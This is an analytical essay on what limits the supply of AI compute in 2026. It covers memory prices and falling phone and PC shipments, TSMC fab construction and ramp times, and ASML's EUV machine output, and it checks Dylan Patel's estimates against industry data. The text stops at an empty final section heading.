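Memory costs for phone makers rose to about four and a half times their level a year earlier, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), by the market research firm IDC. IDC counted 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier. This was the largest drop it had ever recorded.

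In August, IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December, it expected a fall of 14%, to 1.09 billion. But it also cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones, to 953 million (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Phone makers may have brought some production forward, since IDC noticed in October that a few of them were building more phones before supply tightened further.

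Computers have done about as badly. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that IDC forecasts shipments of 255 million PCs in 2026, down 13.9%, and 227 million in 2027.

SemiAnalysis's written base case in March, a 10% to 15% fall in consumer shipments, was about right. But in the interview that month, Patel said phone shipments might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. His forecast was much too low for 2026 and probably will be for 2027.

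Cheap phones were affected most because memory is a larger part of their cost. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which by Patel's rough figures used to cost Apple about $50 and cost about $150 by March 2026. On a $1,000 phone, Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to buyers. A $150 phone with 4 gigabytes would cost about $34 more to make, which may be more than the maker's profit. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Part of that drop comes from phones whose prices have risen above $200. IDC expects Android shipments to fall by 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments by only 2.8%.

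Cheap phones have less memory, so when the lost sales are mainly cheap phones, memory use falls by a smaller percentage than shipments. About 180 million fewer phones and 41 million fewer PCs shipped in 2026 than in 2025. If each of those phones would have had 4 gigabytes of memory and each PC 16, the drop freed about 11 billion gigabits. That matches the 10% scenario in the table and is enough to make 8% to 11% more HBM.

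If that estimate is roughly right, memory prices had to rise more than fourfold before consumers gave up about a tenth of their memory. Memory is only part of a phone's cost, so a huge rise in memory prices raises the phone's price by a much smaller percentage. More buyers will drop out in 2027 as higher costs reach the shops, but getting more memory for AI this way still takes large price rises.

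TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. It expects DRAM and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, to take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If both forecasts hold, spending on everything except memory would fall by about a tenth in 2027. That seems hard to believe, given how many data centres these companies are building. But even if the true share is well below 68%, a lot of the extra money will pay for higher memory prices rather than more hardware.

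蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that TrendForce expects memory makers to keep shifting DRAM production from consumer devices towards servers in the fourth quarter. It also expects phone makers' allocations to remain tight, and says the supply of DRAM for PCs may shrink in 2027. Even so, servers are short of memory. Suppliers can't always make the types that servers need, because they lack components and packaging capacity and can change their production lines only to a limited extent.

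DRAM prices are rising more slowly. They rose by 47% in the second quarter, according to TechSpot. TrendForce expected a smaller rise of 13% to 18% in the third quarter, partly because it had lowered its forecast of consumer demand, as TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported. It expects a rise of 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter and steadily smaller rises in 2027. Together, its quarterly forecasts for 2027 imply that DRAM will cost 8% to 31% more at the end of that year than at the start. So TrendForce doesn't expect consumers to cut their purchases fast enough to bring prices down.

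### Chips already in data centres

Many customers rented NVIDIA's H100s for six months to three years. When a contract ends, the owner can offer the chips to whoever will pay most.

Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the data centre around it. He reckons the market rent would have fallen from about $2 an hour in 2024 to about $1 in 2026 if NVIDIA had been able to make as many new chips as customers wanted. Instead, some AI developers were signing two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for chips that were already about two years old. Patel thinks the rent depends on what an H100 can earn because buyers can't get enough new chips, and that an H100 earns more now because it can run better models than it could in 2023.

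The previous customer was usually running AI too, so s in the ceiling above doesn't change. This route has a large effect on who has the compute but almost none on the total amount.

Few chips are available this way. Patel says that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has more than 98% of its compute on contracts longer than three years. When SemiAnalysis looked for small clusters in early 2026, it contacted every chip rental company it knew, but other customers had already taken everything.

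High rents add a little to the total stock of compute because owners keep running old chips they would otherwise have scrapped. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was still running models on NVIDIA's 2020 generation of chips in late 2025, and Rasgon says that companies use such chips "very, very profitably". Other buyers are therefore unlikely to get many second-hand AI chips soon.

### Older fabs

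TSMC also has a lot of capacity on older nodes, and most of it isn't in short supply. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview and co-wrote *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, asked why the industry couldn't make AI chips on those nodes.

He compared NVIDIA's A100, introduced in 2020 on a 7-nanometre node, with its B100, made on a 4-nanometre node. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better design, which NVIDIA could repeat on the old node. He guessed that TSMC has about as much capacity at 7 nanometres as at 3, perhaps 150,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yielded half as much compute, the 7-nanometre fabs might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

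A total of 50 gigawatts looks too high for a single year. At Dylan Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 150,000 wafers a month at half the yield would give the equivalent of about 16 gigawatts of Rubin a year. That would still be a lot of compute, but reaching 50 gigawatts would take about three years.

Patel replied that counting operations leaves out most of the difference. Newer chips work mainly with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so a comparison on 16-bit numbers understates their advantage over the A100. More importantly, a large model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran one of its models on 160 chips. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second inside a chip, at about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and at about a tenth of that between racks. A 7-nanometre chip has less computing power, so the model needs more chips and the data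 spends more time on the slower links between them.

As evidence, Patel said that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips at a given speed of response, though they do only two or three times as many operations. But he also pointed out that both are made on the same generation of process. The gain therefore came from design and networking, and some of it would presumably carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts that engineers could transfer only some of the improvements, and that someone may try if compute becomes valuable enough.

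Memory is a stronger objection to making AI chips in old fabs. A 7-nanometre AI chip needs HBM and advanced packaging, as a Rubin does, but would do less computing with them. As long as HBM is the tightest limit, each stack used in an older processor leaves one fewer for a better one. The case for old fabs improves if N3 capacity becomes the tighter limit.

The old fabs would be hard to convert to memory. Logic and DRAM fabs use many of the same kinds of machine, but in different proportions and set up for different steps. A logic chip is mostly transistors under many layers of wiring. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny, very deep capacitor, which takes specialised etching and coating equipment to make. Patel notes that EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer but less than 20% for DRAM. Even upgrading a DRAM fab to the next generation of DRAM means replacing many machines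 and changing the chemistry.

A fab's building is easier to reuse. Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips because memory makers lacked space for new machines. But Micron still has to fit out the fab for DRAM, so the purchase is closer to new construction than to switching a production line between products. In the short run, manufacturers can make more AI processors by making fewer phone processors, and more HBM by making less phone memory, but they can't use spare logic capacity to make up for a memory shortage.

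### Is there anything left to take?

Patel said in March that phone and PC makers had "no more capacity" to give up to AI, and that shifting any more was "sort of impossible" because NVIDIA had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

Numbers from Patel's own firm contradict that. If AI was taking just under 60% of N3 in 2026, about 40% was left for phones, computers and other products, and Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take much of that in 2027. NVIDIA can be TSMC's largest customer without having displaced the others. Later in the same interview, Patel predicted that falling phone sales would release DRAM for AI chips.

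Some memory capacity could also still move to AI. IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term agreements cover about half of DRAM and NAND capacity, according to Gangwar. If all of that half goes to AI, reallocation could at most double AI's supply. The limit may be a little higher, since some of the agreements could be with phone or PC makers.

Patel was probably making a looser point. He was asked what would limit AI compute in five years, and he's right that reallocation can't do much over that period. If AI companies start with 60% of N3 wafers, taking all the rest would let them sustain growth of 2.5 times a year for about seven months. If their share does reach 86% in 2027, that increase will account for nearly five of those seven months.

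## How long does it take to build a chip factory and bring it to full output?

Once there is little chip capacity left to shift from phones and computers to AI, AI companies can get more chips only as fast as manufacturers add capacity. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. So a factory reaches full output three to five years after work on it begins.

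The date companies announce is usually the start of volume production, which comes after the fab is built and before it ramps up to full output. At that point the fab is selling wafers, but it may be making only a small fraction of the number planned.

Wei sometimes gives longer figures. In July, TSMC said the whole effort takes more than five years, and five to seven for A14, a node due in 2028. Those figures include developing the manufacturing process, whereas a company building another N3 fab can copy one that already works. Wei also brought up the five years when an analyst asked about rival foundries, and a long lead time is a good argument for customers to stay with TSMC.

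### From land to full output

Before building a fab, a manufacturer needs land with enough water and power, and permission to build on it. This took about half a year for a new TSMC fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, according to *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠 南市府承諾加速行政程序、完善產業配套* (蔡, 2026). TSMC's construction team visited the mayor at the end of 2025. At that point, the city could already hand over the land within three months. TSMC signed the contract for the site in June 2026 and then started building.

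The building and its cleanroom come next. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, describes a large fab with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines. Each machine has about 50 connections for electricity, gases, chemicals and other supplies, or about 100,000 in all. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in late April 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025) and plans to start moving in machines in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). That allows about 29 months for the building.

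Engineers then install the machines and qualify the process by running test wafers and adjusting each machine until the new fab's chips match those from a working fab. Chen said the machines would arrive at the second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, about nine months later. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that qualifying the lines and ramping up production can take up to a year after installation.

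During the ramp, engineers raise the yield and start more wafers each month. TSMC, for example, began high-volume production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025, but didn't list it among its sources of revenue for the first quarter of 2026. N2 brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. TSMC expects to more than double N2's yearly capacity in 2027, according to 张.

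A new N3 fab should ramp faster than that, because TSMC has already solved most of the problems with the process. Chiam and colleagues note that the first version of N3 had poor yields. Engineers in the new fabs won't have to go through that again.

The length of the ramp makes a big difference to early output. Suppose a fab has a planned output of K wafers a year, and its production rises in a straight line from zero to that rate over T years, where T is at least one. In its first year it makes

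K ÷ 2T wafers.

A fab planned for 30,000 wafers a month makes 360,000 a year at full output. In its first year, it makes 180,000 if the ramp takes one year and 90,000 if it takes two. At Dylan Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin chips, that is enough for 3.3 or 1.6 gigawatts, compared with 6.5 gigawatts a year at full output. A forecaster who assumes full output from the day the fab opens will overestimate its first-year output by a factor of two to four.

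### Fabs in Arizona and Taiwan

TSMC's recent projects vary a great deal in how long they take:

| Fab | Announced | Construction began | Volume production | Announcement to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab, 4-nanometre | 2020 | about 2021 | late 2024 | more than 4 years |
| Second Arizona fab, N3 | by December 2022 | by December 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | at least 4½ years |
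| Kaohsiung, Taiwan, N2 | see below | see below | late 2025 | about 2 years |
| Tainan, earlier N3 fab | April 2026 | by October 2026 | first half of 2027 (planned) | 9 to 14 months |
| Tainan, extra N3 fab | October 2026 | no public date | first half of 2028 (planned) | 15 to 20 months |

TSMC built its first Arizona fab on empty land. TrendForce reported at one point that the project was running a year late. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, the fab reached volume production in late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. That met the 2024 target TSMC had set in 2022.

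The second Arizona fab is taking longer than the first, although being on the same campus made it easier to start. When TSMC (2022) announced that construction had begun, it planned to start production in 2026. It later delayed the start to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers urged it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October it settled on the third quarter of 2027.

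If TSMC could bring the date forward when customers pressed for it, slow construction probably wasn't the only cause of the delay. Wei said in July that the schedule for further building in Arizona would depend on the market. So the four and a half years partly reflect how urgently TSMC wanted the fab, and may be a poor guide to the minimum time needed to build one in Arizona.

The two-year figure for Kaohsiung comes from an industry source in 三立新聞網's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* (2026), who was praising the government's help. TSMC had announced a fab for older nodes there in 2021, so the two years probably start from its later decision to make N2 there instead, by which time the site was no longer empty.

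The schedules for the two N3 fabs in Tainan also look too short for building on an empty site. TSMC announced the earlier one in April 2026, on the same call where Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build. If it opens on time in the first half of 2027, TSMC must have started work well before the announcement or already had a building it could use.

TSMC decided to build the extra Tainan fab because of strong customer demand, according to Liu in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) adds that neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the fab's size or said whether the site is ready. The city has promised to help with land, water, power and permits, which suggests that some of this work remains. But a date 15 to 20 months away makes sense only if TSMC has already done a good deal of the work, and the later end of that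 range is more believable.

These dates also help to separate capacity that AI demand induced from capacity that was coming anyway. By December 2022, when the AI boom had barely begun, TSMC already planned to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab. AI demand can therefore have induced only the output that the fab makes earlier than it otherwise would have. In Japan, TSMC has switched its planned second fab to 3-nanometre chips, with production due in 2028. That mainly changes what the fab will make, since TSMC already planned to build it.

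The evidence that AI demand caused new capacity to be built is stronger in Tainan. TSMC says it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but made an exception for N3 because of AI. Some of that capacity may still take space that later nodes, such as N2 or A14, would have used, because TSMC prefers to keep its land in Taiwan for its newest node so that the fabs are near its researchers.

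TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) says the fab has no public production date. If building takes 29 months, as it did for the third fab, and installing and qualifying the machines takes another nine to twelve months, volume production would start in the first half of 2030.

### Why building takes longer in the United States

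Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, says that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow American permitting and to American builders not working around the clock. Semiconductor Digest's account of the same comparison gives 34 months for Europe and specifies that the American figure runs from design and permits until the fab can start making wafers.

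Research by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found a much smaller gap across 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. According to TrendForce, the average time from groundbreaking to production was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States, a difference of less than three months. Japan was the fastest of the countries TrendForce lists, at 584 days.

CSET's comparison starts at groundbreaking, while Exyte's also includes the permitting that comes before it. If both are roughly right, most of the American delay happens before groundbreaking. But CSET's average includes many older and smaller fabs, and Exyte's figure for Taiwan may rest on an unusually quick project. According to Semiconductor Digest, the Taiwanese example is a single very large fab that took about 20 months.

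CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains that a company has to pass state, local and federal reviews before building in the United States. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* quotes a 2017 White House report that called the process "slow, unpredictable, and lacking in transparency", though it also credits the reviews with limiting harm to the environment and local communities. The permit seems to have been the last obstacle at the third Arizona fab. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* reports that TSMC started work within hours of receiving it.

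Taiwanese officials do much of this work before a company asks for it. Tainan began planning land, water and power for chip fabs before the boom in generative AI, according to 蔡. It zoned the land for industry, got approval from the interior ministry and started developing the site. TSMC could then build soon after deciding to, without the years of preparation that follow that decision in an American project.

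Taiwan can't keep building this fast indefinitely, because it will run out of prepared sites and have to prepare more. In October, Wei said TSMC had close to 20 fabs under construction around the world. They all need builders and machines at the same time, which may make a 20-month schedule harder to repeat.

### From the wafer to a finished chip

Epoch AI estimates that making and packaging AI chips takes 10 to 16 weeks after a fab starts production. The memory has to arrive before packaging starts, about 8 weeks before the finished chip ships.

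After that, a contractor builds the chips into servers, and the data centre's owner installs and tests them. This probably takes another one to three months if the data centre has power and space ready.

### Quicker ways to add capacity

Manufacturers can raise output much sooner if they don't need a new building. TSMC's N3 output rose by perhaps 30% in the first half of 2026, before any of its new N3 fabs had opened.

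Part of the increase came from converting machines that used to make 5-nanometre chips. This may have reallocated some capacity that could have gone to AI, since NVIDIA makes its Blackwell chips on the 5-nanometre family of processes, but TSMC's revenue doesn't show much of a loss so far. Multiplying TSMC's total revenue by each node's share of wafer revenue suggests that N3 grew from roughly $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $15 billion in the third, while the 5-nanometre family stayed at about $13 billion. Higher prices may hide some fall in the number of 5-nanometre wafers, but TSMC has probably also got more wafers out of the machines it didn't convert.

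TSMC can also send part of the work to other fabs. Only some of a chip's layers need the finest patterns, so when N3 lines are full, a 7-nanometre or 5-nanometre fab can make some of the coarser layers, leaving the N3 machines free for work that only they can do. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that TSMC was doing this wherever it could. The gain is limited because each wafer still needs time on the N3 machines, and once those are fully used, the other fabs can't raise output any further.

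A manufacturer with an empty cleanroom needs only to install and qualify machines, which takes about nine months to a year if the machines are available. TSMC has little empty space left, so it plans to close Fab 2 and Fab 5, two old fabs in Taiwan that use smaller wafers, and use the space to support advanced chips. It says it can still supply the old fabs' customers from elsewhere.

Buying a used fab, as Micron did in Taiwan, saves the time needed to acquire land, get permits and construct the main building. The buyer still needs time to get and install machines, and may also have to remove the old ones and change the supply lines. Converting a used fab should therefore take longer than equipping an empty cleanroom but less time than building a new fab.

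Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer capacity. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity by about 70% during 2025, and it would be very hard to raise N3 wafer capacity that quickly. Packaging lines print much coarser patterns than logic fabs do and don't need EUV machines.

Customers can also go to other companies for packaging. TSMC has passed CoWoS work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and NVIDIA used Amkor for H200 chips meant for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's rival packaging method for some of their chips. Expanding packaging capacity still requires new buildings in the long run. In July 2026, officials broke ground on the 90-hectare second phase of a science park in Chiayi, which is mostly for TSMC's packaging plants, TechNews reported.

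### A decision made in December 2026

Suppose a manufacturer decides this month to build a new N3 fab. In the fast case it has a prepared site in Taiwan, and in the slow case it has to start from nothing in the United States:

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | already done | 12 months, to December 2027 |
| Building and cleanroom | 12 months, to December 2027 | 29 months, to May 2030 |
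| Installing machines and qualifying the process | 8 months, to August 2028 | 12 months, to May 2031 |
| Making and packaging the first chips | 10 weeks, to October 2028 | 16 weeks, to September 2031 |
| Installing them in a data centre | 1 month, to November 2028 | 3 months, to December 2031 |
| Fab reaches full output | August 2029 | May 2033 |

The fast case allows 20 months from the decision to volume production. That matches Exyte's example in Taiwan and the later end of TSMC's schedule for the extra Tainan fab, though how those months are split between the building and the machines is a guess. The fast case also assumes that ASML can deliver EUV machines on time and that there is enough memory for the chips.

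The slow case allows a year for permits, which is another guess, then uses the third Arizona fab's schedule for construction and Nikkei's upper figure for qualification. The total is 53 months, about as long as the first Arizona fab took from announcement to production. A project can take even longer, as the second Arizona fab has, if the manufacturer loses interest for a while.

If the manufacturer already has an empty cleanroom, it can skip the first two steps, and the first chips would reach a data centre between late 2027 and the middle of 2028. Without an empty cleanroom, no capacity is added for almost two years, even in the fast case. In the slow case, if a developer's five-year contract signed this month persuades the manufacturer to build, the first chips from the new fab arrive just as the contract ends.

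## What limits the supply of lithography machines?

A manufacturer that decides in December 2026 to build an N3 fab can open it in 20 months only if its EUV machines arrive on time. ASML, the only company that makes them, said in October that it expects to fall short of customer demand in both 2027 and 2028. So even when AI demand leads a chipmaker to build a new fab, that fab may have to compete with other new fabs for machines.

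### How an EUV machine works

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For most layers they coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that light alters, and project a pattern onto it from a mask, which works like a stencil. According to Patel, an N3 wafer goes through about 70 of these rounds. About 20 of them print patterns fine enough to require EUV light, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest.

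EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength that the best DUV machines use. The machine produces it by releasing tiny droplets of tin and hitting each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light. Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML owns, makes this light source.

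Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors by coating a curved surface with many extremely thin layers, and a flaw in the layers or the curve can ruin a mirror. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors. If so, ASML needs roughly 1,200 for the machines it produces in 2026, which is too few for a mass-production line but a lot for what Patel describes as nearly artisanal work.

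ASML can't build a machine without Zeiss's optics. On ASML's July call with investors, transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst assumed that strong demand for N3 would keep ASML selling the 3600D, an older EUV model. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, replied that production of the 3600D would nearly end in 2026 because ASML would have used up the Zeiss optics that the model requires.

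The moving stages, one holding the mask and the other the wafer, are also hard to make. They slide in opposite directions while the machine exposes a patch of the wafer measuring 26 by 33 millimetres, and the machine repeats this dozens of times per wafer. Patel says the stages accelerate at about nine times gravity. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres. Errors from several parts add up, so most parts have to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

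Patel says more than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the machine, counting the suppliers of ASML's suppliers. Many depend on a small number of highly specialised workers, who take years to train. ASML can pay for a larger assembly hall, but it also has to persuade Zeiss and many smaller firms to expand at about the same time.

Nobody else is likely to make up the shortfall in machines before 2030. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by then but not to make many of them. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s, and he says it took another five to seven years before a fab used the machines for mass production.

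### How long a chipmaker waits for a machine

In July 2026, Dassen told reporters that ASML was cutting the time it takes to build and test an EUV machine. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that building and testing took about 22 weeks a few quarters earlier and that ASML was aiming for 15 to 16. ASML was shortening its tests, converting some cleanroom space from research to production, and helping suppliers with their own bottlenecks.

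Customers wait more than a year for a machine after ordering it. By July, ASML had filled nearly all its slots for 2027, so a chipmaker ordering now will probably get its machine in 2028 or later, unless another customer gives up a place in the queue. By October, some customers were asking to place orders for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

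ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on several planes, and then assembles and tests it again. Patel says this takes "many, many months". The chipmaker also has to qualify its process on the new machine before it can sell wafers made on it.

So taking six or seven weeks off the build time makes little difference to how long any one customer waits. It matters more for the number of machines ASML can make. If ASML has room to work on b machines at once, and each takes t weeks, its yearly output is

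52b ÷ t.

Cutting the build time t from 22 to 15.5 raises output by 42% without any extra space. ASML is considering two successive increases of 30%, or 69% in total. The shorter build time would cover the first increase and part of the second. For the rest, ASML would need room to build about a fifth more machines at once, or more if its 2026 output already reflects some of the time savings. The formula also assumes that Zeiss and the other suppliers deliver 69% more parts.

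### ASML's plans

ASML makes two kinds of EUV machine. The standard kind, called Low-NA, does nearly all the EUV work in today's fabs. The newer kind, called High-NA, collects light over a wider angle ("NA" stands for numerical aperture) and prints finer patterns. ASML's targets of 65 or more machines a year are for Low-NA alone.

ASML sold about 48 EUV machines of both kinds in 2025. The table shows how expectations for the following years changed during 2026:

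| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | about 70 | about 80 | no figure | just over 100 |
| ASML, April | at least 60 | at least 80 | no figure | no figure |
| ASML, July | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study | no figure |

The April figures come from an interview that ASML (2026) published with its first-quarter results. In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to add 30% to its capacity for 2027 and was "investigating" another 30% for 2028. Analysts on the July call calculated that this meant 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and Dassen used the same numbers in his replies. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said the company could make that many in its existing buildings.

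Dassen told reporters that ASML's expansion plans allow for a new customer, Terafab, a factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). As long as ASML can't fill every order, each machine that goes to Terafab leaves one fewer for TSMC or a memory maker. This is also reallocation, but of machines between fabs rather than chips between buyers. Sending machines to Terafab could even reduce chip output for a few years, because TSMC would probably get a new machine into full use sooner than a company that has never run a fab.

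In October, Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". He was looking for ways to increase supply, especially from 2028 on. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 doesn't depend on the new campus.

This was a change from July, when Fouquet told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, but that demand was still moving. In April he had promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of demand.

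Like the chipmakers, ASML stands to gain from talk of a shortage. Dassen said in July that the current market gave the company more flexibility on prices. But Fouquet's admission is more believable because it is embarrassing after his promise in April. Customers have started to back their orders with down payments, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, so they probably aren't ordering many machines they don't expect to use. ASML hasn't said how large the shortfall is, though, and "not fully" could describe a small one.

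### What High-NA machines add

Very few High-NA machines exist so far. ASML counted two in its sales for the last quarter of 2025, and ASML (2026) reported one in the second quarter of 2026.

High-NA machines could still greatly reduce the work required of standard (Low-NA) machines. Some patterns are too fine for a Low-NA machine to print in one exposure, so chipmakers split them between several masks. ASML says its customers have reported replacing three masks with one on some layers, and cutting the process steps for those layers from 100 to 10. A High-NA machine used only on such layers would do the work of three Low-NA machines if it ran at the same speed.

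Intel is the first company to use High-NA machines for a mass-produced logic chip. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) says Intel uses them in Oregon for some layers of its 18A process, with yields that match those of Low-NA machines. But Intel has also qualified the same layers on Low-NA machines, so it doesn't depend on High-NA yet. On the July call, an analyst recalled that TSMC considered High-NA machines too expensive. Fouquet conceded that they were not yet as mature as Low-NA machines and would save customers money only once they were. High-NA machines will probably make little difference to the supply of AI chips before 2029.

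### Patel's calculation

In March 2026, Patel estimated how many gigawatts of AI chips the world's EUV machines could support. For each gigawatt of Rubin chips, he counted 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers.

The N3 wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million altogether. Patel put the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. He didn't give the number of exposures per DRAM wafer, but his total implies a little under five.

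He then assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounded to three and a half. That many can make a gigawatt of chips every year for as long as the machines last.

Patel thought chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. If ASML shipped 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising gradually to 100 in 2030, there would be about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

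EUV machines are a very small part of the cost of an AI data centre. It takes about three and a half machines to make a gigawatt of chips a year. At $300–400 million each, they cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. If the machines last ten years, they make enough chips for ten such data centres and account for about 0.25% of the total cost. AI companies could pay several times the current price for a machine with little effect on their total costs. Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than it has improved its machines, so until now buyers have mostly waited in a queue instead of bidding against each other.

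### Are the inputs right?

The least certain input is how many wafers a machine processes per hour. Patel used 75, but ASML rates its current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, at 230. At that rate, a gigawatt would take only 1.1 machines.

The rated speed overstates how many wafers a machine processes in practice. Toolmakers quote that speed at a particular dose of light, but fabs often use a higher dose to print cleaner patterns, so each wafer takes longer. Machines also sit idle waiting for wafers or spend time on test wafers. Many of the machines in use are older models rated below 230 wafers per hour.

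These speeds can be roughly checked against TSMC's N3 output. In June, TSMC was making up to 175,000 N3 wafers a month, which would require about 42 million EUV exposures a year at 20 per wafer. That would occupy about 71 machines at Patel's speed, around a quarter of the world's total, but only 23 at the rated speed. If 23 machines were enough for all of TSMC's N3 wafers, it would be hard to explain why chipmakers want more than 85 new ones in 2027. Chipmakers also use EUV for other nodes and for DRAM, so this doesn't prove that Patel's figure of 75 is right, but it suggests that the true speed is much closer to 75 than to the rated 230.

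The machines will also get faster by 2030, which Patel left out for simplicity. ASML plans to rate its next model, the NXE:3800F, at 260 wafers an hour, and expects it to help with capacity around 2028. It has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that it says will allow 330 wafers an hour in 2031. Dassen said ASML would ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that these would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments because more of them would be faster models.

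The 90% uptime matters much less. The number of EUV exposures per gigawatt could change more, in either direction. ASML says DRAM makers are using EUV for layers they previously printed with several DUV exposures, which raises the number. More use of High-NA would lower it.

The table shows how many gigawatts 700 machines would support if one assumption changed at a time:

| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year, all machines for AI | Gigawatts a year, half for AI |
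|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's inputs, unrounded | 3.4 | 207 | 104 |
| 80% uptime | 3.8 | 184 | 92 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 | 276 | 138 |
| 230 wafers an hour | 1.1 | 635 | 317 |
| 3 million exposures per gigawatt | 5.1 | 138 | 69 |

The last column is more realistic than the one before it because, as Patel acknowledged, some machines would go on making chips for phones and computers. The share of one half is only an illustration, but AI would have to take nearly all advanced chip production to get close to 200 gigawatts.

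Patel's figure is also about a year early, because a machine that ASML ships in late 2030 won't be making chips for sale until 2031. Under his projection, there would be about 600 machines at the end of 2029, enough for about 177 gigawatts a year if they all made chips for AI and about 89 if half did.

Even at half, the result is far above current output. The machines already in place in March 2026 could in theory support about 80 gigawatts of AI chips a year, roughly four times the data-centre capacity that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. So the world has enough EUV machines for today's AI chips, but most of them are making other chips, in fabs set up for other products. TSMC can't easily lend machines to a memory maker, so a company that opens a new fab usually needs new ones.

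### Why shipments change total capacity slowly

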